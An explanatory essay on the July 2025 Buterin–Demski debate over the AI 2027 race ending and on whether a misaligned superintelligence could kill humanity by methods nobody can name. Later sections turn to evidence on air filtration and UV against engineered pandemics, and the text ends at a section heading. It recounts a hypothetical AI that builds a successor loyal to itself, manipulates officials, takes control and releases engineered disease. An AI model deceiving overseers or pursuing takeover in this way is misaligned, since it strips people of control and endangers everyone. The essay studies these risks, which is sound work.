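# Would a misaligned superintelligence need a plan we can name to kill humanity?

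## The AI 2027 scenario and the question it raised

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. No company has built one, but several are trying. A superintelligence would be misaligned if it pursued goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Researchers have argued for decades about what would happen if a company built a misaligned one, and some think it could kill everyone. People who doubt this tend to ask for an explanation of how it would do this, detailed enough to check whether anyone could stop it.

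In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that defences against engineered disease, hacking and mass persuasion could prevent the AI in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, from killing humanity in the way the forecast describes. Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AIs pursue the goals that people intend), replied that the AI would probably have a better method than any that humans can describe. Their disagreement raises the question of whether an argument for this danger has to include a method.

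### The race ending

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was the first major release from the AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style. The writers drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about the arrival of advanced AI.

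The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, mostly month by month. By September 2027 OpenBrain relies on a system named Agent-4 for its research. Training has left Agent-4 with a drive to keep doing research and gaining influence, and with almost no concern for what people want. Safety staff notice signs of this, but DeepCent is only two months behind. The story forks when a committee of company and government officials decides whether to keep using the system. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses and rebuilds its AI on a more transparent design. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project* calls the result "utopia (sort of)". In the "race" ending, which Buterin answered, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue.

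In that ending, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. Agent-5 is a superintelligence by the end of 2027. It gives officials excellent advice, and as they come to depend on it, it steers them a little at a time, without seizing anything by force. AI 2027 says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

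The AIs next gain control of the economy. Each tells its own country's military, American or Chinese, that the other side is building terrible new weapons, and both governments open special economic zones where the AIs plan the factories and nobody enforces the usual rules. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries make peace on terms the AIs propose. Each country will replace its AI with a common successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. But China's AI is misaligned too, so Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between two sets of inhuman goals, and it has no rival. By the end of the year its zones are spreading around the world, and most people live comfortably on a basic income with little left to do.

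In mid-2030, Consensus-1 comes to treat the remaining humans as an obstacle to its expansion. It releases engineered diseases that kill nearly everyone within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

### How much of this was a prediction

An illustrative scenario is a detailed story that shows an outcome is possible without predicting its details. *AI 2027* is only partly illustrative. Its writers say their goal is predictive accuracy, and on the large matters they tried to describe what they thought most likely. But Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that 2027 was roughly the team's most likely single year for such AI to arrive, and that their median estimates were later.

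The details of AI 2027 become less of a forecast as the story goes on. At the fork in October 2027, Kokotajlo and his co-authors warn that from that point on they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They could have said only that the AI would find some way to win, but they stayed specific because they thought much of the project's value came from having to work out the details.

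Lifland distinguished the scenario's details from its outcome more clearly in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the scenario. He called the safety techniques that OpenBrain tries in the story an existence proof, plausible enough to argue about, and said the team had no confidence that any of them was the specific thing that would happen. He recalled giving perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the story assigns to its AI. He described the deaths as "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs are running everything and everyone defers to them, and the bioweapon as a mechanism that the team had "posited". Buterin therefore critiqued a passage to which the writers had little commitment, but it was also their only account of how people die, so critics had no other method to examine.

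### The exchange of July 2025

Vitalik Buterin (2025) published *My response to AI 2027* on 10 July. Most critics of the scenario had disputed its dates. Buterin mentioned that he expected superhuman AI later than 2027, but he accepted the scenario's timetable and its hostile AI for the sake of argument. He did not debate whether superintelligence is dangerous by default, and focused instead on how the scenario's AI kills humanity.

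He did not accept the whole scenario. His main objection is that AI 2027 gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves, even though the same scenario has cancer and ageing cured by 2029. He argues that if technology moves that quickly, filters, sensors and secure software should spread quickly too, so the fast timetable supports his case as well as the scenario's. He expects "the world's second-strongest AI" to help install these defences. The race ending has no friendly second-strongest AI, and whether one would exist is one of the main disagreements between the two sides.

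Buterin argues that none of the familiar routes to human extinction is close to certain to work against a prepared population, so people can still raise or lower a leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else. He used nearly the same phrase, "far from a slam-dunk", for disease, hacking and persuasion. But he wrote that a war fought with engineered disease would still be extremely dangerous, and he called both his own reasoning and *AI 2027* speculative.

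The next day, Kokotajlo (2025) copied the whole post to LessWrong, a forum where many AI risk researchers write, and commented on it passage by passage in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He thanked Buterin, agreed with several of his policy conclusions, and challenged him to write a short alternative scenario in which the defences hold. His main objection was that by 2028 no trustworthy AI of comparable strength would be left to build those defences.

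Demski replied in the comments under that post. He read Buterin as accepting the story up to the point of doom and then attacking each of the AI's tools in turn, which he thought was the wrong approach. He argued that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better way to kill people than any specific plan humans could think of, so finding flaws in those plans offers little reassurance. He also raised an objection similar to Kokotajlo's, that the defences in this scenario would come from the AIs.

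Demski's summary of what Buterin conceded is nearly right, but it leaves out the disagreement over whether the rest of the world would also advance. Anyone who accepts the scenario as written, with every advanced AI on one side, also accepts that no one can be relied on to build Buterin's defences. Buterin was asking why the scenario should go that way.

The two camps are closer on policy than their argument might suggest. Buterin wrote that slowing the arrival of superintelligence would make it less risky, and that a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the best way to do it. A year later, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo and Larsen were promoting a plan for an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over many years. The camps differ over what else is worth doing. Buterin wants a large defence effort and wants AI capability spread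 among many holders, and he fears the plan to build one dominant, well-behaved AI. If Demski is right, much of the defence effort could go into blocking attacks that a superintelligence would never need to use.

Buterin and Demski both assume a misaligned superintelligence and ask what it could do. Researchers also dispute whether an AI would become misaligned in the first place, but nobody in the exchange tried to settle that.

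### Takeover and extinction

Takeover and extinction are easy to confuse in this debate. Takeover means an AI gains control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not anyone is killed. Extinction means every human dies, whereas a catastrophe, a collapse of civilisation or a takeover could leave survivors.

The race ending contains both, about two and a half years apart. Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027. During 2028 and 2029 the AIs run the economy and advise the governments, poverty disappears, medicine cures most diseases, and hardly anyone suspects that something is wrong. If the story stopped on New Year's Day 2030, it would describe a complete takeover in which humanity was alive and, by most material measures, better off than ever. (The scenario puts the heading "Takeover" over 2030, the year of the deaths, but by the definition above the takeover happened earlier.)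 Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that Agent-5 cares far more about reliability than speed, because a few years' delay would lose it only a sliver of what it stands to gain, while a failed attack could lose it everything.

One outcome does not have to lead to the other, either. Asked whether a misaligned AI would kill all humans, Lifland put the chance below 50 percent and said that many of his co-authors had been close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario. He reasoned that such an AI could keep people alive with very little sacrifice, by moving them out of the way of its factories and expanding slightly more slowly. It might do so because it cared about them a tiny amount, or as part of an implied bargain with distant aliens who care about them. This is consistent with his description of the deaths as overdetermined if he meant that an AI in that position would have the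 power to kill everyone many times over, and left open whether it would use that power. In the scenario's footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland also say they think it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about humans to some extent.

The difference between extinction and catastrophe matters just as much, because Buterin's argument is mainly relevant to it. He set out to show that an AI could not count on a sudden and total victory. A war that killed most people and left scattered survivors would support that claim, but it would still be the worst event in history and might leave the AI in charge. Anyone who fully accepts his reasoning has reason to think extinction is less likely, but weaker reason to think takeover is.

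After the killing in the scenario, robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival. AI 2027 says in a footnote that "arguably" only a few people died, but everyone died in the ordinary sense of the word, which Buterin and Demski both use.

### Three questions in one

The exchange runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Could a misaligned superintelligence kill every human?
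- What method would it use?
- Does analysing the methods that people already know help to settle whether it could?

A person can be confident that the AI could kill humanity without knowing how it would do so. This is roughly Lifland's position on the race ending. The comparison with chess shows that the position is at least coherent, because a beginner playing a grandmaster can expect to lose without being able to name the winning move. Someone who names a method and sees it refuted can also rightly remain just as worried, if the method was only ever an example.

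The comparison with chess is incomplete because we know that chess can be won and how often grandmasters beat beginners, but nobody has seen anything kill a species of eight billion that lives on every continent and can fight back. The task may not be possible for an agent with a given starting position and resources. One way to find out is to assess how each means that people understand would fare, as Buterin did for three of them. This assumes that we can learn something about the unknown means from the known ones, and Demski's reply amounts to denying that we can learn much.

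The argument depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose Buterin is entirely right about air filters, secure code and personal AI advisers. If known methods are a fair guide to unknown ones, those defences should lower the chance of extinction a good deal. If not, they should remove only the share of the danger that came from known methods, and neither man estimated how large that share is.

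## The case that the AI would find its own method

Demski's objection to Buterin rests mainly on his claim that the AI's method would be "probably better than any specific plan we can come up with". He gave no argument for this in his comment, but he hardly needed to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, had been making one to much the same readers since 2008. Demski had also based his own account of optimisation, in *Meaning & Agency* (2023), on the idea behind Yudkowsky's argument.

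Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A misaligned superintelligence has some reason to want every human dead.
2. The world contains many ways of killing people that no human has described.
3. The superintelligence is much better than people at finding such ways and at judging which of them would work.
4. It will use whichever way it judges most likely to succeed, and it can also use any plan that people have described.
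5. So its method will probably be better than any plan people can describe, and finding flaws in those plans gives little reassurance.

Buterin granted the first premise for the sake of argument, and the fourth is close to a definition of a competent agent. The remaining questions are what undiscovered methods exist and how well an AI could find them.

The conclusion also doesn't show that the AI would succeed. A method can be better than every human plan and still fail, just as the best of a hundred designs for a perpetual motion machine still fails. Predicting extinction requires the further claim that at least one method within the AI's reach is good enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky needs that claim because he predicts that everyone would die, but Demski could criticise Buterin's inference without it, since showing that an inference is bad doesn't require proving the opposite conclusion.

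### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote the best-known statement of the case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, under *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they give the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. They can't predict its moves, because that would take someone at least as good at chess as Stockfish, but they can easily predict that it would beat them. They expect that as an AI acting in the real world gets smarter, its actions will likewise become harder to predict, while it becomes easier to predict that it will get what it was aiming for.

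This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The term comes from the article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote much of the material about AI alignment.

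People usually forecast how something will end by forecasting the steps that lead there, but Arbital argues that you can predict the end without being able to predict the steps. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Suppose you play Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If it has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each one 5 percent. Now replace it with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the odds you wrote down. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. You expect this because you know that Deep Blue picks moves that help it win, and your forecasts of single moves leave that out.

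You should also react in opposite ways to a surprising move, depending on which program made it. Suppose you expected move x and Deep Blue plays z. It must have estimated a higher chance of winning after z than after x (EU[z] > EU[x] in Arbital's notation), so z is probably stronger than you realised, and you should lower your estimate of your own chances. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, so if it plays z, the move is probably as bad as it looks. Yudkowsky drew the same contrast in 2008, in a line that *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) uses as an epigraph. He wrote that intelligence is unpredictable in a "creative" way and a random number generator only in a "noisy" one.

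A reasoner with unlimited computing power would never be in this position, because it could work out the whole game from the rules. Some people therefore worry that the idea only names our ignorance. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Vingean agency*, one reader replied with the example of a helium balloon. Someone who knows about the density of gases can predict that the balloon will rise, and that prediction is just as useful even though a powerful enough computer could have reached it by tracking every molecule.

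### What the prediction depends on

The older posts are more explicit about what a person has to know before making this kind of forecast. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. He says this confidence requires knowing that the friend wants him to make his flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of his 2008 posts, also discusses how outcomes can be predictable when the actions leading to them are not.

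Yudkowsky called the situation remarkable, but one commenter under *Belief in Intelligence* thought it was ordinary, because the same is true of every control system. A thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room at 20°C, even though nobody can say when the heating will come on. Similarly, the commenter argued, we predict that Kasparov will beat ordinary masters because his record shows that he can.

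This makes the inference more respectable, but it also shows where the confidence comes from. Stockfish, thermostats and drivers all have long records of success at the task in question, and a superintelligence has none. Yudkowsky's list for the airport also leaves out a condition too obvious to mention, which is that a road goes there. Nobody can yet assume the same about killing every human. (Whether chess is a fair guide to contests in the real world is a further question, which people have tried to test.)

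### Why the world has to be "rich"

Without a record, the argument relies on a claim about what kind of place the world is. Arbital's term for this is a rich domain, and *Rich domain* defines it in two parts. A domain is rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that:

- it has too many possible strategies, too irregularly arranged, for us to search through all the best ones; and
- what we know about how it works does not let us easily prove that some event can't happen or that some goal can't be reached.

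Tic-tac-toe has neither property. Anyone can learn to play it perfectly, and Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. Extra intelligence doesn't help against a defender who has covered every option. *Rich domain* puts tic-tac-toe, a purely logical game, at the bottom of a scale that rises through chess and Go to the human brain, the internet and the real world.

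A game played by real people on a real table ranks higher on the scale than the same game on paper. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways of winning at chess that are not chess moves, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referees, or switching the pieces when nobody is looking. Software has already found such options. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs through random variation and selection, to produce a circuit that would keep a regular beat. The algorithm arranged the transistors into a radio, which picked up a signal from nearby equipment. It had no understanding of electronics, but it tried designs an engineer would not have considered. Arbital accepts that an AI could surprise people in this way while being less capable than they are overall.

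An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. It is strongly uncontainable if it can win using facts that people lack, so that they wouldn't recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it in advance. For example, someone in the eleventh century would understand how running river water over the walls could cool a house, but they could study a drawing of an air conditioner carefully and still not see how it would help, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. Defenders can't protect themselves from a strongly uncontainable agent by collecting ideas for attacks and checking each one, because they might check the dangerous idea and judge it harmless.

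The argument depends most on the premise that the world is rich, meaning that it offers a very large number of ways to kill everyone. If killing everyone were like tic-tac-toe, with a few routes that people understand, a careful defender could block them all, and no amount of intelligence would help the attacker. Buterin's method of taking the routes one at a time would then be right. If the world is rich, he has examined only a handful of the options, and they are the ones people think of most easily.

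But the second half of the definition concerns what people can rule out, so a domain can be rich and still contain no route to a particular goal. We might be unable to prove that a building has no secret exit even if it has none. Similarly, a physical connection between two things does not guarantee that an AI could use it. Arbital concedes that although a pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the moon, an AI probably could not make any use of that.

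Arbital's estimate is also more modest than the page's title suggests. For any superintelligence with options more complicated than reporting which mathematical statements are provable, Arbital recommends assuming at least a one-in-three chance that the AI is cognitively uncontainable. Someone could accept that figure and still think people could probably foresee everything the AI might do. Even an uncontainable AI might lack a way to kill everyone. So someone who accepts everything on these pages has good reason to distrust a list of blocked attacks, but would need further reasons to be nearly certain of extinction.

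### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of the outcome, and their book explains why by distinguishing hard calls from easy ones. A hard call is a prediction of the path events will take, and an easy call is a prediction of where they will end up. Quirk quotes their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a sympathetic but critical review. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the ice will melt. Nobody knows which lottery numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you won't win.

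Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, writes in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book doesn't predict when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will require a new kind of AI, or what steps the AI would follow to outwit and kill people. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the easy call is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider it a very easy call that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. They define superintelligence as an AI smarter than all of humanity put together, not just smarter than the best individual humans.

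Their best guess about the method is "weird technology" that people didn't know was possible, and they compare us to the Aztecs facing guns. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes another of their comparisons, between a cavalry regiment from 1825 and a modern military. These examples show that a technologically weaker side can lose to something it couldn't have imagined, but they give less support to the claim that it would go extinct. The Spanish took over the Aztec empire, but more than a million people in Mexico still speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language.

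The easy calls also rest on two different kinds of reason. Ice melts because almost every way the molecules could move leads to water, so nothing has to steer them. Stockfish wins because it picks the rare sequences of legal moves that checkmate its opponent. The prediction that AI would kill us resembles the Stockfish case, since most of what could happen on Earth leaves some people alive. Something would have to aim for the exceptions, or at least for a goal that rules out human survival. Quirk complains that the comparison with physics hints at near the certainty of a natural law, and he is right that the argument can't supply it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that easy calls sometimes fail. In their last chapter they mention Vesna Vulović, who survived when her plane broke up in the air in 1972, though anyone would have predicted her death.

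Both reviewers think alarm is justified even if we are much less confident that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Adler thinks even a 1 or 2 percent chance of everyone dying is an outlandish risk to tolerate if anything can be done about it. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less sure that it would choose to. He doesn't think it matters much whether the chance is 10, 50 or 90 percent.

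### Why they told a story anyway

Part II of the book is a detailed story in which an AI kills everyone. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises one part of the plot, in which the AI secretly causes a wave of disease so that people will rely on it for the cure. It may seem odd that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote this story, given their view of hard calls.

In the book's *Resources for Part II*, they write that the story "isn't a prediction" and that a longer book would have told several. They included it because stories can persuade people in ways that dry reasoning can't, and because they see value in imagining the future concretely. They also warn readers not to get attached to one version, since a story can be very unlikely even if each choice in it is plausible. If a plot depends on ten choices and each has a 70 percent chance of being right, the chance that all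 ten are right is under 3 percent. Where they could, they described several of the AI's options to suggest that other versions of the story end badly too.

They are more committed to the final chapter of the story, in which the AI transforms the Earth and spreads into space. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they call it their best guess about what is physically possible. Each technology in it is speculative, but they think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence's technology would come close to the limits set by physics.

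Quirk didn't much like Part II, though he wasn't sure what he would have done instead. He worries that a concrete story is easy to criticise, and that readers who find holes in it may think they have refuted the whole book, even though the case doesn't depend on it. Demski made much the same complaint about Buterin's response to *AI 2027*. The complaint is fair, but those who make it must also accept that the story adds no support to the case, except with readers who couldn't picture such a thing happening at all. The support has to come from the general argument about search and richness, which some critics say nobody can test.

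### A scenario as a lower bound

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In it he described an AI that builds microscopic machines and uses them to strike the whole human population at once. He called this his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful AI would do it, meaning that the AI could do at least this much and that a smarter one would probably find something better. He chose molecular machinery, or nanotechnology, because he thought existing analysis already showed that enough of it was physically achievable.

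Let p be the chance that a method we understand would succeed if the AI used it. The AI can choose that method or any other, and having more options never reduces the best chance available to it. If it judges its options accurately, its chance of success is therefore at least p, even if we know nothing about the other methods.

If p is high, the argument is strong and the unknown methods hardly matter. If p is close to zero, so is the floor, and the argument provides almost no evidence either way. Refuting the scenario therefore removes real support for the conclusion, while refuting the book's story does not. Buterin's essay can be read as an attempt to lower the floor for the three methods he examined. Demski's reply works only if something other than the floor supported the conclusion.

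Yudkowsky also wrote in the list that critics of his scenario used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. He said he had heard less of this since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system. The example shows that people can badly underestimate what better prediction will achieve. But AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so people who think experiments limit the pace of progress can also cite it.

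### An attack from outside the model

In cryptography, attackers have got past a defence that worked against the attack it was designed for. Cryptographers had designed ciphers to withstand an opponent who intercepts messages and tries to undo the mathematics. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover a secret key without doing so, by measuring how long a device took to do its calculations. The designers had thought of encryption as a mathematical operation, but a physical machine has to carry it out, which takes time and uses power. Such attacks are now called side-channel attacks.

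A review of the ciphers' mathematics would have found no errors and would not have revealed this danger. We should expect such surprises in a rich domain, and this one happened to experts whose job was to imagine attackers. A gap in an expert's model can also come to light without an attacker. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) opens with Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15.

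The cipher case supports Demski's premises better than it supports a prediction of extinction. Kocher's attack needed a device whose timing someone could measure, and its success is no reason to think that every goal can be reached by a hidden method. Kocher published countermeasures along with the attack, and engineers redesigned their systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that any safeguard against a superintelligence has to work the first time, because if it fails nobody will be left to repair it. That is a good reason to fear an unknown method if one exists, but it doesn't make one more likely to exist.

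### What a critic has to deny

Since the argument names no method, a critic can't answer it by defeating one. The critic has to reject one of its general claims.

A critic could deny that any sufficient method exists. People live in many places and in very different conditions, and perhaps nothing an AI could build in the relevant time would reach all of them. The second half of the definition of richness makes this denial hard to prove, but the critic may reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that such a method exists. Adler puts the burden on the critic. When people tell him that intelligence isn't everything, he asks whether they are sure and how they know.

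A critic can also accept that such methods exist but deny that the AI could find one. Quirk doesn't think the book proves that an AI would have the creativity to invent radically new options for itself, though he was discussing how an AI's goals might change. Others think that discovery depends on slow experiments that no amount of thinking can replace. Or the AI might know what to do but lack the factories, materials or time to do it. According to Adler, the journalist Timothy B. Lee fully expects an AI to escape from a laboratory and do serious damage one day, but doubts that it could cause extinction, partly because he doubts that being so intelligent makes such a difference. Yudkowsky and Soares answer objections like these in the book. Its *Resources for Chapter 6* lists two of them: that an AI stuck inside a computer is no threat, and that decisive technology would take even a superintelligence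 a long time to develop.

Buterin's essay implies a different objection. He could accept that unknown methods exist and that an AI might find some of them, but still hold that preparing for the known ones would make humanity much harder to kill by any means. He would then have to reject the argument's last step, that if the AI has a better method, we can learn little from the known ones. This objection requires unknown attacks to have something in common with known ones, such as needing to reach people's bodies or needing machines that someone could detect or switch off.

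## The case that defences against known attacks would matter

Buterin mainly objected that *AI 2027* makes only the attacker much stronger, which he thought contradicted the scenario's own pace of invention. The scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing, and a chart beside the story lists nanobots among the emerging technologies of 2030. Buterin agreed that many of the defences he had in mind couldn't realistically be installed quickly in today's world. But the scenario is set in a world with more advanced technology, and he thought a fair test had to give that technology to both sides.

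Kokotajlo saw no contradiction. He pictured the leading AI companies absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors during 2028. The amazing technologies would still arrive, but nearly all of them would come from AIs working towards misaligned goals. This reply is about who would own the defences. He agreed that a friendly AI of similar ability could foil any particular method, including bioweapons, if it prepared carefully.

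Buterin was promoting defensive technology well before *AI 2027* appeared. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wrote that people should speed up technology but favour the kinds that help us defend ourselves over the kinds that help us do harm. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In an interview with Wiblin and Harris, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he divided defensive technology into large-scale physical defence, defence against disease, cyber defence and defence against misinformation. His answer to *AI 2027* is mostly about the last three.

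### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Against disease, Buterin proposed three kinds of protection that people could combine:

- cleaner indoor air, through filters, better ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light (UV);
- tests that run in the background, some to tell people within hours that they are infected and others to pick up unfamiliar viruses in the environment; and
- treatments that strengthen the immune system against many diseases at once, and that are easier to make locally than the Covid vaccines were.

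He estimated their combined effect using the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. When some people are immune, epidemiologists use the effective reproduction number, R, which is lower. *Factors Associated With Measles Transmission in the United States* explains that an outbreak can sustain itself if R is above 1, and that transmission dies out if R is below 1. Nobody would be immune to a newly engineered disease, so R0 is the right place to start.

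Buterin suggested that better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, that infected people learning at once that they should quarantine might cut it by a factor of 3, and that even a crude boost to immunity in the airways might cut it by a factor of 1.5. If the three effects are independent, they multiply:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

He gave the total as perhaps 10 to 20, "if not more", and said this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. Epidemiologists usually put the R0 of measles at 12 to 18. Dividing by the reduction gives the number of people each case would then infect:

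| Reduction in transmission | If measles has an R0 of 12 | If measles has an R0 of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18 times | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 20 times | 0.6 | 0.9 |

At the bottom of Buterin's range, measles would still spread in a population without immunity. At 18, it would be exactly on the threshold in the worst case, so his claim holds for the whole usual range of R0 only above 18, near the top of his range.

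The usual range may be a poor guide to any one place. In *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings*, Fu, Sbarra and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of measles transmission to 172 surveys of blood antibodies from 57 countries. Only 12.8 percent of their central estimates of R0 fell between 12 and 18, while three quarters were lower and 12.2 percent were higher. The median for surveys from 2011 to 2019 was 5.17, which a tenfold reduction would lower to about 0.5. But where R0 is well above 18, all of Buterin's measures together would not be enough.

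This variation matters less for extinction than for ordinary public health. A disease that dies out in some places and spreads in others would be a catastrophe, but it would leave survivors. Getting R below 1 limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. An outbreak that starts with 1,000 people ends after about 3,000 infections if each case leads to two thirds of another on average, and after about 10,000 if each case leads to 0.9 of another.

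Buterin gave no source for his three factors and clearly meant them as rough. He said they were far from the theoretical best. Researchers have tested some of the technology behind the first factor in care homes.

### Trials of cleaner air

The largest recent trial gave a disappointing result. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned care homes in England to use portable air filters in shared rooms and bedrooms or to carry on as usual. In the 91 homes that completed the trial, residents with filters averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, against 1.04 for the others. The adjusted ratio of the two rates was 0.92 (95 percent confidence interval 0.64 to 1.33). The filters may therefore have prevented a worthwhile share of infections or none at all, but a fourfold reduction,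 which would be a ratio of 0.25, is far outside the interval.

Germicidal UV did about as well in an Australian trial. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, switched UV devices on and off in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four facilities over more than two years. The ratio on their main measure was 0.91, and the interval again included the possibility of no effect. When they modelled the trend over the whole period, they found 12.2 percent fewer infections a week with the devices on. They had not planned that analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

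A Danish trial reported much larger effects from far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that can be used in occupied rooms within set exposure limits. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) compared ten facilities without lamps, one with lamps in its common rooms, and one with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. After adjustment for age, the facility with lamps only in common rooms had 88 percent fewer infections needing hospital treatment than the ten without. But the facility with more lamps had only 31 percent fewer, and the interval for that figure included no effect. The weaker result with more lamps suggests that something else differed between the buildings. The trial wasn't randomised, the paper lists the lamps' manufacturer among its affiliations, and Kristensen and colleagues call the findings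 preliminary.

If the factor for air were the 1.09 implied by the English trial instead of 4, Buterin's total would fall from 18 to about 5, and each measles case would infect between 2.5 and 3.7 people. This substitution is crude, because the trial counted infections among frail residents and didn't measure R. The trial was also a weak test of Buterin's proposal, because the bedroom filters ran on their quietest setting. They cleaned 60 cubic metres of air an hour, which is fewer than two air changes an hour in a room of 36 cubic metres. Mechanical ventilation in high-risk parts of hospitals usually provides 12, according to *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites a tuberculosis outbreak at a university where 14 to 15 air changes an hour in the classrooms cut infections among close contacts by 97 percent.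 A single outbreak can't establish the size of the effect, but it suggests that the amount of clean air matters.

More powerful machines might not solve the whole problem. Hay and colleagues suggest that most infections in care homes may pass by touch or at close range, where filtering the room's air does little. Suppose cleaner air doesn't affect a quarter of transmission. Even if filters cut the rest by a factor of 4, overall transmission would fall only by a factor of about 2.3 (since 0.25 + 0.75/4 is about 0.44), and Buterin's total would drop from 18 to about 10. The result is the same if a quarter of transmission happens in buildings without filters.

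### Why planners still favour air

Lerner and colleagues recommend cleaning indoor air anyway, for reasons close to Buterin's. People spend about 90 percent of their time indoors, and the most contagious diseases tend to travel through the air. Nobody knows in advance which pathogen someone might engineer, but filters and lamps work against a wide range of them and can be running before anyone notices an outbreak. This makes clean air a general defence, one that blocks a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

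Equipment that runs all the time has to meet a harder standard than equipment used only in an emergency. It has to be cheap enough to run every day, safe over years of exposure, and quiet and simple enough that people keep it switched on after the last pandemic has faded. Hay and colleagues doubted that care homes would have accepted more filters or stronger ones, because of the noise, the cold draught and the cost. For now, Lerner and colleagues recommend in-room air cleaners and UV lamps that treat only the air near the ceiling. They think far-UVC is very promising but that its long-term safety and effectiveness are still open questions. One concern is that ultraviolet light can set off reactions in the air that produce ozone and fine particles. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested for both in a small conference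 room.

Few buildings have such equipment. Only 5 of the 91 English care homes used any air filter before the trial began. Hay and colleagues estimate that supplying all of England's roughly 15,000 care homes for five years would cost up to £154 million. That is far less than a pandemic costs, but it is hard to justify on their results. Some local projects elsewhere are large, such as the Los Angeles trial in *Classroom air quality in a randomized crossover trial*, which covered 350 classrooms in 17 elementary schools. Better evidence on UV should come from a randomised trial in nursing homes, whose plan Cornille, Luneau and colleagues (2026) have published in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*.

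### Detecting a disease nobody has seen

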